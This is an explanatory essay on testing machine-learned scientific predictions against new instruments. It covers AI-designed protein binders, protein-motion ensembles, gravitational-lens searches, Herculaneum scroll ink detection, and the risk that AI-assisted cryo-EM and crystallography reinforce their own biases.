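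Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these rates with a typical 10 to 15%, a figure the company calculated from the public database Proteinbase. That is a rough comparison, since the designs in the database had different targets and budgets. A better one uses entries to open competitions that Adaptyv had tested against the same targets:

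| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Chance could easily explain the differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH, but not for the other four. Adaptyv describes the 15-PGDH result as a more than threefold improvement. The arithmetic is correct, but each side of the comparison had only one binder. Claude also had access to reports or results from the TREM2, RBX1, Nipah and EGFR competitions while it worked.

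Laboratory tests were necessary because the computer scores were poor predictors of which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein bound, although their confidence scores were nearly as high as those for targets with many binders. The scores were more useful for comparing designs against the same target, and 49% of Claude's top-ranked designs bound. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, achieved a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets.

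Shanehsazzadeh describes the evidence as "binding, not structure or function". Nobody determined the structure of a design or tested whether it changed what its target does. Each design had a predicted position on the target, but a design attached somewhere else could produce much the same binding signal. When researchers solved the structures of earlier designs that had passed similar computer filters, they found that those designs generally bound as predicted.

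The campaign data include one indirect check on the predicted positions, in which Twist tested 233 binders against the mouse versions of their targets. If the positions were right, one might expect binders to fail more often when the amino acids they supposedly touch differ in the mouse. But 52% of the binders with five or more such differences still bound the mouse protein, compared with 36% of those with none. This is weak evidence against the positions, because many of the differences may not affect binding and the results varied greatly between targets.

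Crystallography or cryo-EM could show where a design binds, but each structure takes far more work than a binding test. Checking whether the design functions as intended requires other tests, first in cells and eventually in patients. Adaptyv describes binding as only the first step towards a drug.

### Why can't one structure score a moving protein?

The enzyme adenylate kinase closes around two small molecules, helps them react, and opens again to release the products. A single predicted structure can't describe that cycle. BioEmu, a model from Microsoft, generates thousands of structures per hour. It aims to produce an ensemble, a collection of structures in which each shape appears about as often as the real protein adopts it. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes training BioEmu on AlphaFold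 structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, and 500,000 stabilities measured by cDNA display proteolysis.

Existing structures can test whether BioEmu finds the right shapes. Crystallographers have often captured the same protein both open and closed, for instance by adding a molecule that holds it shut. For proteins with large movements of this kind, BioEmu reproduced 83% of the known shapes to within 3 Å. But two crystal structures don't show how much of its time the protein spends in each shape.

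If a protein loop is open 60% of the time and closed 40%, a crystal contains copies in both positions. The density map averages over them, but the deposited structure may show only the open one. A model that always predicts an open loop then gets a perfect score against that structure, while an ensemble with the correct proportions loses points for the 40% of its structures that are closed.

*sampleworks* (2026) reports that structures in the Protein Data Bank typically disagree with their own experimental data by about 20%, and attributes most of this to using one structure to describe a protein that takes many shapes. Some entries list alternative positions, but developers leave these out when they train structure predictors. In a test on 791 protein segments with two known shapes, three current predictors mostly produced whichever shape was in their training data. They kept some of that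 bias even when researchers guided them with simulated, noise-free density maps that gave both shapes equal weight.

Averaging also hides which parts move together. Two loops that are each open half the time would produce the same average density whether they open together or alternate. If a drug fits only when both loops are open, its binding site exists half the time if they open together and never if they alternate.

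### What simulations and experiments can supply

Molecular dynamics simulations can produce everything BioEmu tries to predict. A computer calculates the forces on each atom and moves the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. But the forces are approximate, and simulating a millisecond of motion takes around a trillion steps. A good score against a simulation therefore shows that a model reproduces the simulation, which may be wrong.

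Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, compared BioEmu with simulations of 50 proteins that weren't in its training data. For 39 of them, BioEmu agreed well with the simulations on which parts were most flexible. The study also examined ten proteins that change shape when a small molecule binds. BioEmu found both shapes for nine of the ten, but it favoured the bound shape even though the small molecule was absent and the unbound shape should have been more stable. The researchers suggest that this bias came from the structures BioEmu was first trained on. In three proteins linked to cancer, BioEmu also couldn't distinguish mutations that drive the disease from those that don't.

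The proportions of a protein in each shape are hard to predict because they are so sensitive to energy. Lewis and colleagues report errors below 1 kcal/mol, but by the formula for stability, an error of 1 kcal/mol would turn a true 50:50 split between two shapes into a predicted 84:16.

In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to BioEmu that also handles small molecules and DNA and predicts how shapes change over time. For proteins and protein complexes, it finds around half of the states seen in simulations. They caution that its predictions of slow changes have not yet been shown to be accurate. BioEmu2 learned its motions from simulations, so comparing it with more simulations is unlikely to expose errors they share.

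Some of BioEmu2's predictions are specific enough to test in principle. A disordered stretch of the protein PUMA folds into a helix when it binds another protein, MCL-1. In about three-quarters of the successful BioEmu2 runs, PUMA first formed a helix that was not in its final arrangement. Gastegger and colleagues note that such routes are difficult to observe directly. For adenylate kinase, the predicted speed can be compared with experiments. When the small molecules it binds were present, the protein closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of the BioEmu2 runs, and single-molecule experiments have found that it opens and closes over tens of microseconds. The comparison is rough because the runs began before the small molecules had bound.

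Several kinds of experiment can each provide part of the evidence needed to test an ensemble. NMR can show which hydrogen atoms come close together and whether a protein is switching between shapes. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) used NMR distances from five proteins chosen because BioEmu had produced wrong or partly misfolded shapes for them, so these cases don't show how often BioEmu fails. Each NMR distance is an average weighted towards the moments when the atoms are closest, and different ensembles can give the same average.

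Single-molecule experiments avoid averaging by following one protein at a time, but they typically record only one distance within it, and researchers must first label the protein. Cryo-EM can sort frozen molecules by shape and count them, as researchers did for GroEL with cryo-ET, but each study takes a lot of time and money.

Researchers can study how fast proteins change shape with time-resolved X-ray experiments. They trigger a change in many molecules at once, for example by heating the sample with a laser pulse, then measure them after a series of delays. Wolff's *Development of X-ray Methods for the Investigation of Protein Dynamics* includes one such experiment on an enzyme in solution. The method can show when the average shape changes, but the molecules soon stop changing in sync, and scattering from a solution doesn't give the positions of individual atoms.

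Diffuse scattering could help with the problem of the two loops. In crystallography, the regular repetition of the molecules produces bright spots called Bragg peaks. As AIP's *Emerging indicator of protein dynamics demonstrates good reproducibility* (2021) explains, these reveal only the average density. Moving atoms make the repetition imperfect and scatter a faint signal between the peaks. The pattern of this signal depends on which atoms move together. Crystallographers traditionally discarded it as background, but two models of a protein's motion can match the peaks equally well and predict different diffuse patterns, so the signal can distinguish between models that the peaks barely can.

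Part of the diffuse signal comes from whole molecules shifting in the crystal, and researchers have to separate that part from the signal produced by motion within the protein. The protein may also move differently in a crystal than in a cell.

### Building a data bank for motion

Sensitive X-ray detectors already exist, but few laboratories can use them to interpret diffuse scattering. The Astera Institute, a research funder, is paying for a three-year, $5 million project called diffUSE to change this. According to Vanderbilt University's *Beyond the fold* (2025), the project began in June 2025 and also involves Cornell University and the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers plan to study 15 proteins first and share all their data and software. In their first major test, they will try to detect how binding a small molecule changes the motion of five proteins. They hoped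 to know whether they can do this within 18 months, or by about the end of 2026.

The project also needs software that can calculate the diffuse pattern an ensemble should produce, including the contributions of water and small molecules. Without it, nobody can use the measured pattern to score a prediction. AIhub's *Towards experiment guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a separate effort to improve AlphaFold's predictions by steering it with existing experimental data so that it produces ensembles. The data used for steering can't then serve as an independent test of the result.

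Fifteen proteins is a small start compared with the 479 domains in the stability dataset. Fast assays currently give only one or two numbers per protein, and the methods that reveal more about motion cover few proteins. The table lists the best available test for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Best present test | What it really measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutation makes a small domain less stable | cDNA display proteolysis | Resistance to two proteases | Larger proteins, and conditions inside cells |
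| A mutation harms a protein's function | Deep mutational scanning | Survival in one chosen selection | A suitable selection for each function |
| A designed protein binds its target | Surface plasmon resonance | Attachment at a sensor surface | Where it binds, and with what effect |
| It binds at the predicted site | Crystallography or cryo-EM | Average structure of the complex | Throughput |
| A protein can adopt a second shape | Crystallography or cryo-EM | Shapes stable enough to capture | Short-lived shapes |
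| It spends a given share of its time in each shape | NMR, cryo-EM or single-molecule experiments | Averages, counts of frozen molecules, or one distance | Atomic detail for many proteins |
| Two parts of a protein move together | Diffuse scattering | Linked motions in a crystal | Routine data collection, and software to score predictions |
| A slow change follows a particular route | Time-resolved X-ray or single-molecule experiments | Change in the average shape, or in one distance | The path of every atom in a single molecule |

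## In which other sciences did a prediction wait for an instrument?

No instrument can yet fully check BioEmu2's predictions about slow protein motions. In astronomy, oceanography and the study of ancient scrolls, there are cases where a new instrument has already arrived. A case would be fully convincing if somebody published a machine-learned prediction, a new instrument then produced data that the predictor could not have seen, and somebody counted how many predictions held and how many failed. CASP meets the first and last of these conditions every two years, but mostly with instruments that laboratories already had.

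### Gravitational lenses in blurry images

A massive galaxy bends the light of anything behind it. If a more distant galaxy lines up with it almost exactly, the distant one appears as arcs, several images or a ring. Astronomers call the nearer galaxy a strong gravitational lens and use the effect to measure its mass, including its dark matter. One in every 1,000 to 10,000 galaxies is such a lens, so astronomers use neural networks to search survey images for them.

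Atmospheric blurring makes gravitational lenses hard to identify from the ground. Most lenses should have rings with a radius of less than one second of arc, which ground-based surveys can't resolve, according to Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A*. In a blurred image, a smudge beside a galaxy could be a lensed arc, a spiral arm or an ordinary neighbour. In one earlier search, experts accepted only 89 of the 3,500 candidates picked by a neural network.

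The Euclid space telescope, which the European Space Agency launched in 2023, takes images with a blur of 0.16 arcseconds. Storfer, Magnier and colleagues (2025), in *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE). I*, compared its findings with a search of ground-based images, where the typical blur was 0.7 to 0.9 arcseconds for two of the telescopes involved. They had trained two versions of a neural network on 773 images of known or suspected lenses and 36,000 images of other galaxies. The networks picked about 10,400 of 8 million galaxies, and human inspectors chose 1,346 new lens candidates from those.

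Euclid's first survey images covered 23 square degrees of the same sky. The networks had picked 55 galaxies there, and Euclid's own team had searched the area separately:

| Networks' picks | Number | Sure or probable lens in Euclid's list | Possible lens in Euclid's list | Not in Euclid's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by human inspectors | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected by human inspectors | 45 | 2 | 1 | 42 |
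| All | 55 | 10 | 3 | 42 |

If "sure or probable" counts as a success, 80% of the candidates the human inspectors accepted were successes, compared with 18% of everything the networks picked. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the inspectors. But they also rejected two good candidates that one of the networks had scored above 0.99.

With only ten candidates, the true rate for such candidates could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The ground-based search also found only a small part of what was there, since Euclid's team reported 183 candidates in the same area.

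The order of events is a bigger problem, because Euclid's team released its list on 20 March 2025, before Storfer and colleagues submitted their paper on 7 May. They had started work in early 2024, so the networks' selections may well predate Euclid's list, but only a dated public record could prove it.

The rest of their list could still provide a proper test. Storfer and colleagues project from four successes among six that about 700 of their 1,001 least certain candidates, give or take 200, are sure or probable lenses. The journal published that projection in February 2026, and Euclid will photograph much more of the area in the coming years.

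Euclid's first major data release, in November 2026, allowed a larger comparison. It covers about 2,000 square degrees, where astronomers had already reported many lens candidates, mostly from ground-based images. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts re-examined these candidates in the new images and judged 303 to be sure lenses and 246 to be possible ones.

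These candidates were identified before Euclid imaged them, but their success rate is still unknown. Lines and colleagues report 549 successes and mention that some earlier candidates turned out to be clear non-lenses, but don't say how many. A separate paper on the re-inspection is in preparation. The total of 549 also combines the networks' finds with those of other methods.

Euclid's new search found 96% of the 303 sure lenses. That figure measures how well the search recovers lenses already known to be good. It leaves out the failed candidates, so it is not the missing figure.

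### Does a sharper image settle the matter?

Euclid's grades are expert opinions. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, found that some graders were much more generous than others. Astronomers can also test a candidate by calculating whether a plausible mass would bend the light into the observed shape. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1) The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B* (2025) reports that such calculations ruled out six candidates that experts had called probable lenses.

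Definite confirmation of a lens usually requires spectroscopy, which measures redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies as the universe expands. If the arc and the galaxy it surrounds have different redshifts, the arc comes from a galaxy far behind. Lines and colleagues describe a "sure" lens whose arc seems to have the same redshift as the galaxy it surrounds, which suggests that it isn't a lens. Two lenses labeled only "possible" are almost certainly real.

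Spectroscopy is much older than Euclid, so astronomers could have checked some ground-based candidates without waiting for the new telescope. Lin, Toro Bertolla and colleagues (2026), in *DESI Strong Lens Foundry. IV*, confirmed 55 candidates with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. Storfer and colleagues used other large telescopes to observe seven of their own candidates, which they had picked as promising, and confirmed all seven. Such observations take time on some of the world's most sought-after telescopes. Euclid photographs thousands of candidates during its normal survey, so it brought higher throughput as well as finer resolution.

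### Sea heights between satellite tracks

Slight slopes in the sea surface accompany ocean currents, so oceanographers can map currents by measuring the surface's height from space. For decades, satellites measured that height only along a line directly below them, leaving wide gaps between tracks. *Joint calibration and mapping of satellite altimetry data using trainable variational models* (2021) reports that the best maps missed features smaller than 100 kilometres and neural networks had shown some success at filling the gaps.

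The SWOT satellite, launched in December 2022, measures the height of a wide strip of sea on every pass. In *Scale-aware neural calibration for wide swath altimetry observations*, Febvre, Ubelmann and colleagues (2023) describe its two-dimensional view as the first of its kind. An oceanographer could check a machine-learned map made without SWOT data against the heights SWOT measured on the same day.

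The earlier machine-learned ocean maps can't count as an example without a score for their accuracy. Somebody may have measured it, but a score is hard to find. *Improving Eddy Detection from Wide-Swath Altimetry with Multimodal Data-Driven Models* (2026) cites a reduction of about 10% in mapping error where currents are strong, but that is the benefit of adding SWOT's data to a map. Researchers have also begun to train networks on SWOT's data, and maps from those networks can't be tested against the same data.

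### Ink in the Herculaneum scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it charred a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum. Hundreds are still rolled up because opening them can destroy them. X-ray scans show the layers inside, but most of the ink is carbon, like the burnt papyrus, so the writing hardly stands out.

In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition, trained neural networks to find ink in a scan of the scroll PHerc. Paris. 4. The scan consisted of cubes, or voxels, 7.91 micrometres across. The networks' output showed several columns of Greek. In effect, they had predicted where ink lay on papyrus that nobody had seen for almost two thousand years.

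Scholars already had some reason to believe the result, because ink marked at random would hardly form Greek sentences. That argument is weaker if a network has learned the shapes of letters and can fill them in. In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) guard against this in their own newer networks, which take only tiny regions as input and are never trained on letters or words.

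For a more direct check, the researchers scanned the scroll again at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, which produces very intense X-rays. The new voxels are 2.4 micrometres across, so about 36 fit into one old voxel. At this resolution, the ink appears as bright deposits that a person can see directly in the scan. They located the deposits in three dimensions and projected them onto the digitally flattened papyrus, where the deposits lined up with the text from 2023.

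The reading clearly came first, in 2023, and the comparison followed in June 2026. The test is also good at telling real strokes from invented ones, since a stroke that a network had invented should have no deposit beneath it. Angelotti and colleagues present the result as a match between images and conclude that it confirms the earlier reading, but they don't report in their main results how many letters matched or how many the networks had got wrong. The Vesuvius Challenge organised both the competition and the new study, so it was checking its own success. The researchers designed the comparison around the new scan, and there is no sign that anybody planned it in 2023.

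Vesuvius Challenge's *Finally letters in Scroll 4* reports that the team spent almost two years studying images of another scroll, PHerc. 1667, at a voxel size of 8 micrometres without finding a single letter. The team then scanned the scroll at 2.4 micrometres and aligned the new scan with the old one, so that it could re-examine the areas it had already unrolled digitally. The researchers have since read the whole surviving surface, which contains the lower parts of 22 columns. Anyone who had concluded from the first scan that the scroll was blank would have misread a negative result, as Tycho did with the stars.

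The result may not be due to finer voxels alone, because the team had also tuned the X-ray energy and the distance to the detector. It developed its scanning method partly on broken fragments with visible ink, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *Summer haze comes with ink*. Resolution does matter, though. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise ink on opened papyri from surface relief alone, and the networks did worse as the measurements became coarser.

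A new prediction about a third scroll, PHerc. 139, is still unconfirmed. The scroll's title appears to read "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8", which would be the first evidence that the work had more than one book. Even with the 2.4-micrometre scan, the strokes the networks predict are broad and broken, and the researchers treat them as a rough guide to where the ink is. A scan that showed this ink directly could confirm or correct the title.

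### Purpose, records and failures

None of the three cases passes the whole test. The order is right for the scroll, but there is no count. The 2025 lens search includes a count but doesn't prove the order.

In each case, the instrument was built for other purposes. The European Space Agency built Euclid mainly to study dark matter and dark energy, and SWOT surveys water all over the world. The ESRF built BM18, the X-ray station that scanned the scrolls, for detailed imaging of many kinds of objects. One advantage is that the people who designed the instruments had no stake in whether a particular prediction came true. But the predictions had to wait for whatever the instruments happened to measure. Euclid's first release included only ten of the 1,346 new lens candidates.

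The lens and ink predictions were easy to check later because each was tied to an exact place. A lens candidate has a position in the sky that anyone can look up years afterwards. The scroll's first scan is public, and researchers could find the same patch of papyrus in the second scan. Storfer and colleagues had also kept a record of the candidates their inspectors rejected. Without it, nobody would have noticed that two of them were good. A dated register of predictions would have shown which list came first.

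Failures received less attention than successes. Storfer and colleagues accounted for all 55 picks, but the much larger 2026 comparison gave exact numbers for the candidates that held up and mentioned the others only in passing. Neither the lens comparisons nor the scroll study had an outside assessor, as CASP does.

A better test of lens predictions is about to begin. Euclid's November catalogue lists 24,082 candidates, each with a confidence score. Neural networks, volunteers and experts selected them together. A survey with 4MOST, a new instrument in Chile that can take thousands of spectra at once, should start measuring redshifts for 10,000 lenses around the end of 2026. Lines and colleagues plan to use the results to estimate what share of the candidates in each grade are real.

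This time the predictions are public before the measurements, and the comparison is planned. The result will still depend on which candidates the survey observes, since a sample of mostly "sure" lenses would provide little evidence about the doubtful ones. Astronomers will also have to decide how to count candidates whose background galaxy is too faint to give a redshift. Leaving them out could overstate the catalogue's accuracy, while counting them all as failures could understate it.

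## Is a measurement still an independent check when AI helps to make it?

A neural network's classification of a galaxy as a gravitational lens does not affect the redshift that a spectrograph records. In structural biology, checks are often less independent of predictions because researchers now use AlphaFold and other AI tools to turn raw data into a structure.

Developers trained AlphaFold on structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Biologists use its predictions to interpret new X-ray and microscope data, and they deposit the resulting structures in the PDB. Developers then train the next predictor on those entries and score it against them, which makes the process circular.

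Suppose AlphaFold predicts the wrong shape for a loop in a protein. If the new experimental data are clear there, the biologist will see the mistake and correct it. If the data are blurred, the biologist may keep the predicted loop. The next predictor will then learn the mistake and be scored as correct when it repeats it. The harm therefore depends on how clearly the data show errors in the prediction.

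### Einstein from noise

In the worst case, the data contain no signal. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the microscopist Helen Saibil, includes a picture of Albert Einstein that researchers obtained from 1,000 images of pure noise. Software shifted each image to best match a photograph of Einstein, then averaged the results. Without the shifting, the average would have been close to a uniform grey.

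The trick works because noise matches any picture slightly better in some positions than in others, by chance. If there are 1,000 possible positions and the match scores are independent with an average of zero, the best score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Each shifted image therefore contains a faint trace of the photograph. The trace is the same in every image, so averaging preserves it while the rest of the noise cancels out.

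For a picture of 1,000 pixels whose shifted copies don't resemble one another, the result would be roughly as follows:

| Images of pure noise | Correlation between their average and the picture |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

Collecting more data normally protects researchers against noise, but here it makes the false picture clearer.

Real photographs are less tidy than this example, but *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) gives a general result. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). As the number of noise images grows, the phases of the average approach those of the template (the picture used for matching), although the strengths may differ. Phases largely determine where edges and outlines fall, so the average looks like Einstein without being an exact copy.

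A faint real signal may do little to correct the bias in an average. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied software that rotates noisy sets of points to match a template. If the template is detailed enough, a weak signal's effect on the biased average shrinks at least as fast as the square of the signal's strength, so a signal a tenth as strong has about a hundredth of the effect or less.

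### The HIV dispute

HIV carries spikes made of three copies of its envelope protein, and vaccine designers would like to imitate them. In 2013 a group published a cryo-EM structure of the spike, and critics questioned whether the images contained any spikes. Yin and Ling recount that Richard Henderson explained how choosing particles with a template can produce a convincing map from noise, and that Marin van Heel demonstrated this with random images.

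Choosing particles comes before aligning them. In template matching, software keeps the patches of an image whose similarity to a template scores above a threshold. A threshold of 3.8 standard deviations rejects all but about one in 14,000 patches of noise, but an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about four million positions, so a few hundred patches of noise would pass. They would all resemble the template slightly, because the software selected them for that resemblance.

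In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) searched simulated images of pure noise and collected 200,000 patches that matched a ribosome template. Standard cryo-EM software grouped and averaged these patches into images that looked like a ribosome seen from different sides. In a simulated tomogram of pure noise, 20,000 matches to an enzyme template produced a three-dimensional map with a 0.9 correlation to that template.

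Other structures eventually made the shape of the HIV spike clearer. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) describes two rival structures, one with a cavity at the centre of the spike's tip and one with three helices there, and says two further studies seemed to support the helices. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, researchers then solved the structure independently by X-ray crystallography and cryo-EM. These methods are unlikely to produce the same false shape, because one uses X-rays scattered by a crystal and the other uses electron images of single molecules.

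The two teams overlapped, however, and both used a version of the spike that researchers had engineered to be stable, so an effect of the engineering could have appeared in both structures. Pan (2020) reduced that worry by finding that a full-length envelope protein closely matched the engineered one. None of this shows what was in the 2013 images, but vaccine designers mainly needed to know the spike's shape.

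### When two halves of the data agree

Microscopists usually guard against noise by splitting their particle images into two halves and building a separate map from each. They then compare the two maps at increasingly fine levels of detail. The noise differs between the halves, so detail that appears in both maps should be real. Most published cryo-EM resolutions are the finest level of detail at which the two maps still agree.

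The test fails if both halves share a bias. Balanov and colleagues split their pure-noise images into halves and selected particles from each. Random selection gave almost no agreement between the halves, but template matching and Topaz, a widely used neural network trained to recognise particles, both gave strong agreement. The researchers had lowered the predicted probability at which Topaz accepts a patch from the usual 50% to 25%, but they note that users often do this with faint data.

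Microscopists had discussed this limit during the HIV dispute. Penczek (2013), in *3dem Digest, Vol 74, Issue 3*, warned colleagues that such validation, though harmless, cannot prove a map correct.

Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, offer a stronger test. Researchers replace the fine detail in their particle images with noise and repeat the whole analysis. Any agreement between the halves at that level of detail must then come from the processing, and they can correct for it:

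true agreement = (original agreement − agreement with noise) ÷ (1 − agreement with noise)

If the halves originally agreed at 0.6 and still agree at 0.2 after the substitution, the corrected figure is 0.5. But if researchers substitute the noise after choosing the particles, they also erase any false fine detail that the choice introduced, so the test would count that detail as real. To catch it, they would have to substitute the noise before choosing the particles.

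Another safeguard is to leave something out of the template and see whether it appears in the result, though this supports only the parts that were left out. Many laboratories blur their templates, because noise chosen with a blurred template can only produce a blurred copy. Finer detail must then come from the data or from a bias in a later step. The respirasome study passed a similar test when researchers searched for one complex at a time and found its partners in fixed positions beside it.

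### AlphaFold inside the crystal experiment

Crystallographers need both the strength and the phase of each diffracted beam to calculate a density map, but their detectors record only the strength. In the years before AlphaFold, about 80% of new crystal structures relied on molecular replacement, in which researchers place a similar known structure in a computer model of the crystal, calculate the phases it would produce and combine them with the measured strengths. Because the phases determine the outlines in the map, the first map tends to resemble the known structure.

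AlphaFold can now supply the starting structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that its predictions have worked even where every known structure had failed, and both main crystallography packages include tools for importing them.

*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) automated the process. The program discards the low-confidence parts of a prediction, places the rest in the crystal and adjusts it to fit the X-ray data. It then rebuilds the model and gives it to AlphaFold as a template for the next prediction. After at least three cycles, the procedure produced a largely correct map for 187 of 215 difficult crystal structures (87%). On average, AlphaFold assigned at least moderate confidence to only half of the residues in the failures, compared with 90% in the successes.

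To find out whether a model fits the data or has merely been bent to fit them, crystallographers set aside a small share of the beams, often 5 to 10%, before they start adjusting it. They later use those beams to calculate the free R factor:

free R = sum of the differences between observed and calculated strengths ÷ sum of observed strengths

Suppose three withheld beams have observed strengths of 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 80, 72 and 48. The differences add up to 40 and the observed strengths add up to 200, so free R is 40/200, or 0.20, a typical value for a good model. A model with atoms placed at random would have a free R of nearly 0.6.

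Free R is a single number for the whole structure, so one misplaced loop hardly changes it. The withheld data can also become a less independent check if researchers repeatedly use them to make choices. In each cycle, Terwilliger and colleagues kept whichever of two rebuilt models had the lower free R. With so few choices the effect is probably small, but a program that chose among thousands of models this way would need a second withheld set.

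Crystallographers can test a doubtful loop by deleting it from the model, recalculating the map and seeing whether the loop's density returns. The remaining atoms may have shifted to fit the loop and can preserve a trace of it, so researchers usually readjust the model after the deletion.

Clear X-ray data can show that an AlphaFold prediction is wrong. The density maps in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* came from this procedure, which never used the deposited models. In one protein, several of AlphaFold's side chains still missed the density, while the deposited side chains fitted it closely. The errors also affected residues that biologists care about. Of the 733 that the original publications had singled out for discussion, 53 (7%) had predicted side chains that were incompatible with the maps, the same rate as for residues in general.

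Any leftover bias would have favoured AlphaFold, so disagreements with the maps are strong evidence of errors in its predictions, while agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right. The researchers kept only maps with a free R of 0.30 or lower, so the result provides little evidence about poor data.

### Fitting predictions into cryo-EM maps

In cryo-EM, the phases come from the images. A bad prediction can lead a person or program to misinterpret a finished map, but it doesn't change the map.

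*Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information* (Terwilliger, Poon and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier version of the cycle on 25 cryo-EM maps. Without the maps, AlphaFold placed at least 90% of the backbone within 3 Å of the deposited model for 12 of the 25 proteins. After four cycles of fitting, rebuilding and predicting again, it did so for 20. For part of an antibody, the typical error fell from 3.6 Å to 0.8 Å.

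AlphaFold's predictions might have improved because its training data included similar proteins, not because it used the maps. To test this, the researchers used a piece of a bacterial flagellum whose closest relative in the training data shared only 9% of its sequence and had a very different shape. The error fell from 4.7 Å to 1.7 Å. However, the model rebuilt from the map already had an error of 1.8 Å, so AlphaFold's last step added little here. A test on one protein also can't show how often the method works on new shapes.

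Newer programs use the map during the prediction. *Multiscale guidance of AlphaFold3 with heterogeneous cryo-EM data* (Raghu, Wetzstein and colleagues, 2025) steers a predictor towards shapes that match the density, which helps with proteins that take several shapes. *CryoAtlas* (2026) lists several other methods that combine learned predictors with density. *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) does the same with crystal data and sometimes produces a structure that fits the data better than the deposited one. Because these programs steer towards a close fit, their structures have to be checked against withheld data as much as crystallographers' structures do.

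### Networks that clean up maps

Other networks change the map itself. DeepEMhancer, for example, sharpens noisy cryo-EM maps. Sanchez-Garcia and colleagues trained it on pairs of maps, one as measured and the other sharpened using the atomic model that somebody had built into it, so the network learned what maps look like after people have interpreted them.

In 2024, *Machine learning approaches to cryoEM density modification* tested DeepEMhancer and two similar networks on seven maps. The networks generally made protein easier to interpret but often damaged the density of small molecules. In a map of haemoglobin, two of the three networks erased the oxygen it was carrying. In another protein, one side chain occupied two positions 53% and 47% of the time, and the networks changed these proportions to about 67% and 32%. The training maps are mostly protein, and many of the atomic models used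 in training lack small molecules, so the networks probably treated unfamiliar density as noise.

Developers have since trained networks on a wider range of data. EMReady2, a 2025 network described in *Improving cryo-EM maps by resolution-dependent and heterogeneity-aware deep learning*, also handles DNA, RNA and maps from cryo-ET.

There is also evidence that networks add detail. Balanov and colleagues simulated very noisy images of an enzyme and trained Topaz to find particles in them. When they trained it on the enzyme, the final map had a correlation of 0.24 with the true structure. Training it on a ribosome instead lowered the correlation to 0.08 and produced ribosome-like features in the map. Both correlations were low, and the noise was simpler than in a real microscope. But the images contained no ribosomes, so the features can only have come from the training.

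Networks that fill in missing tilt angles are riskier. *Localized Supervised Learning for Cryo-ET Reconstruction* (2025) explains that without those angles, a cryo-ET reconstruction is ill-posed, meaning that different objects could have produced the same images. The network reconstructs one of those objects based on its training.

*CryoLVM* (2026) describes a network trained to restore wedges of data deleted from known maps. It recovered fine detail that an earlier program lost. This is a fair test when the right answer is known, but nobody has the missing data for a new cell. Comparing the result with the recorded views can't expose a false detail that affects only the missing views.

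Filling in missing data is safer when researchers know a lot about the sample. *Advancing atomic electron tomography with neural networks* (2025) reports a resolution of 0.7 Å for porous gold, with a network that predicted unrecorded views. Its methods can rely on a metal being made of separate, compact atoms, but no rule that simple describes a cell. Averaging many copies of a molecule can expose an invented feature, but a structure that appears only once can't be checked this way.

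Microscopists are still deciding how to handle these maps. In April 2026, Swuec (2026) posted *Looking for feedback on deep learning-based post-processing* to a mailing list, asking colleagues for clear examples of invented detail and for ways to validate a loop visible only in the enhanced map. His own facility could check such a loop with structural proteomics, a separate chemical method. Schmid (2026) replied that an AI-generated map is "an interpretation", as useful or misleading as a person's. He wanted laboratories to deposit maps that others can reproduce from the data, and to show AI versions beside them. Otherwise, he wrote, new networks could be trained on AI maps "in a feedback loop".

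### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins examined the experimenter's regress, a more general form of this problem, in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but physicists couldn't tell whose detectors worked without already knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth.

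Physicists tried to escape the regress by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. Collins objected that this assumes gravitational waves affect a bar in the same way the pulses do. In his account, the dispute ended when physicists agreed on which experiments to trust, and the data alone had not forced that agreement.

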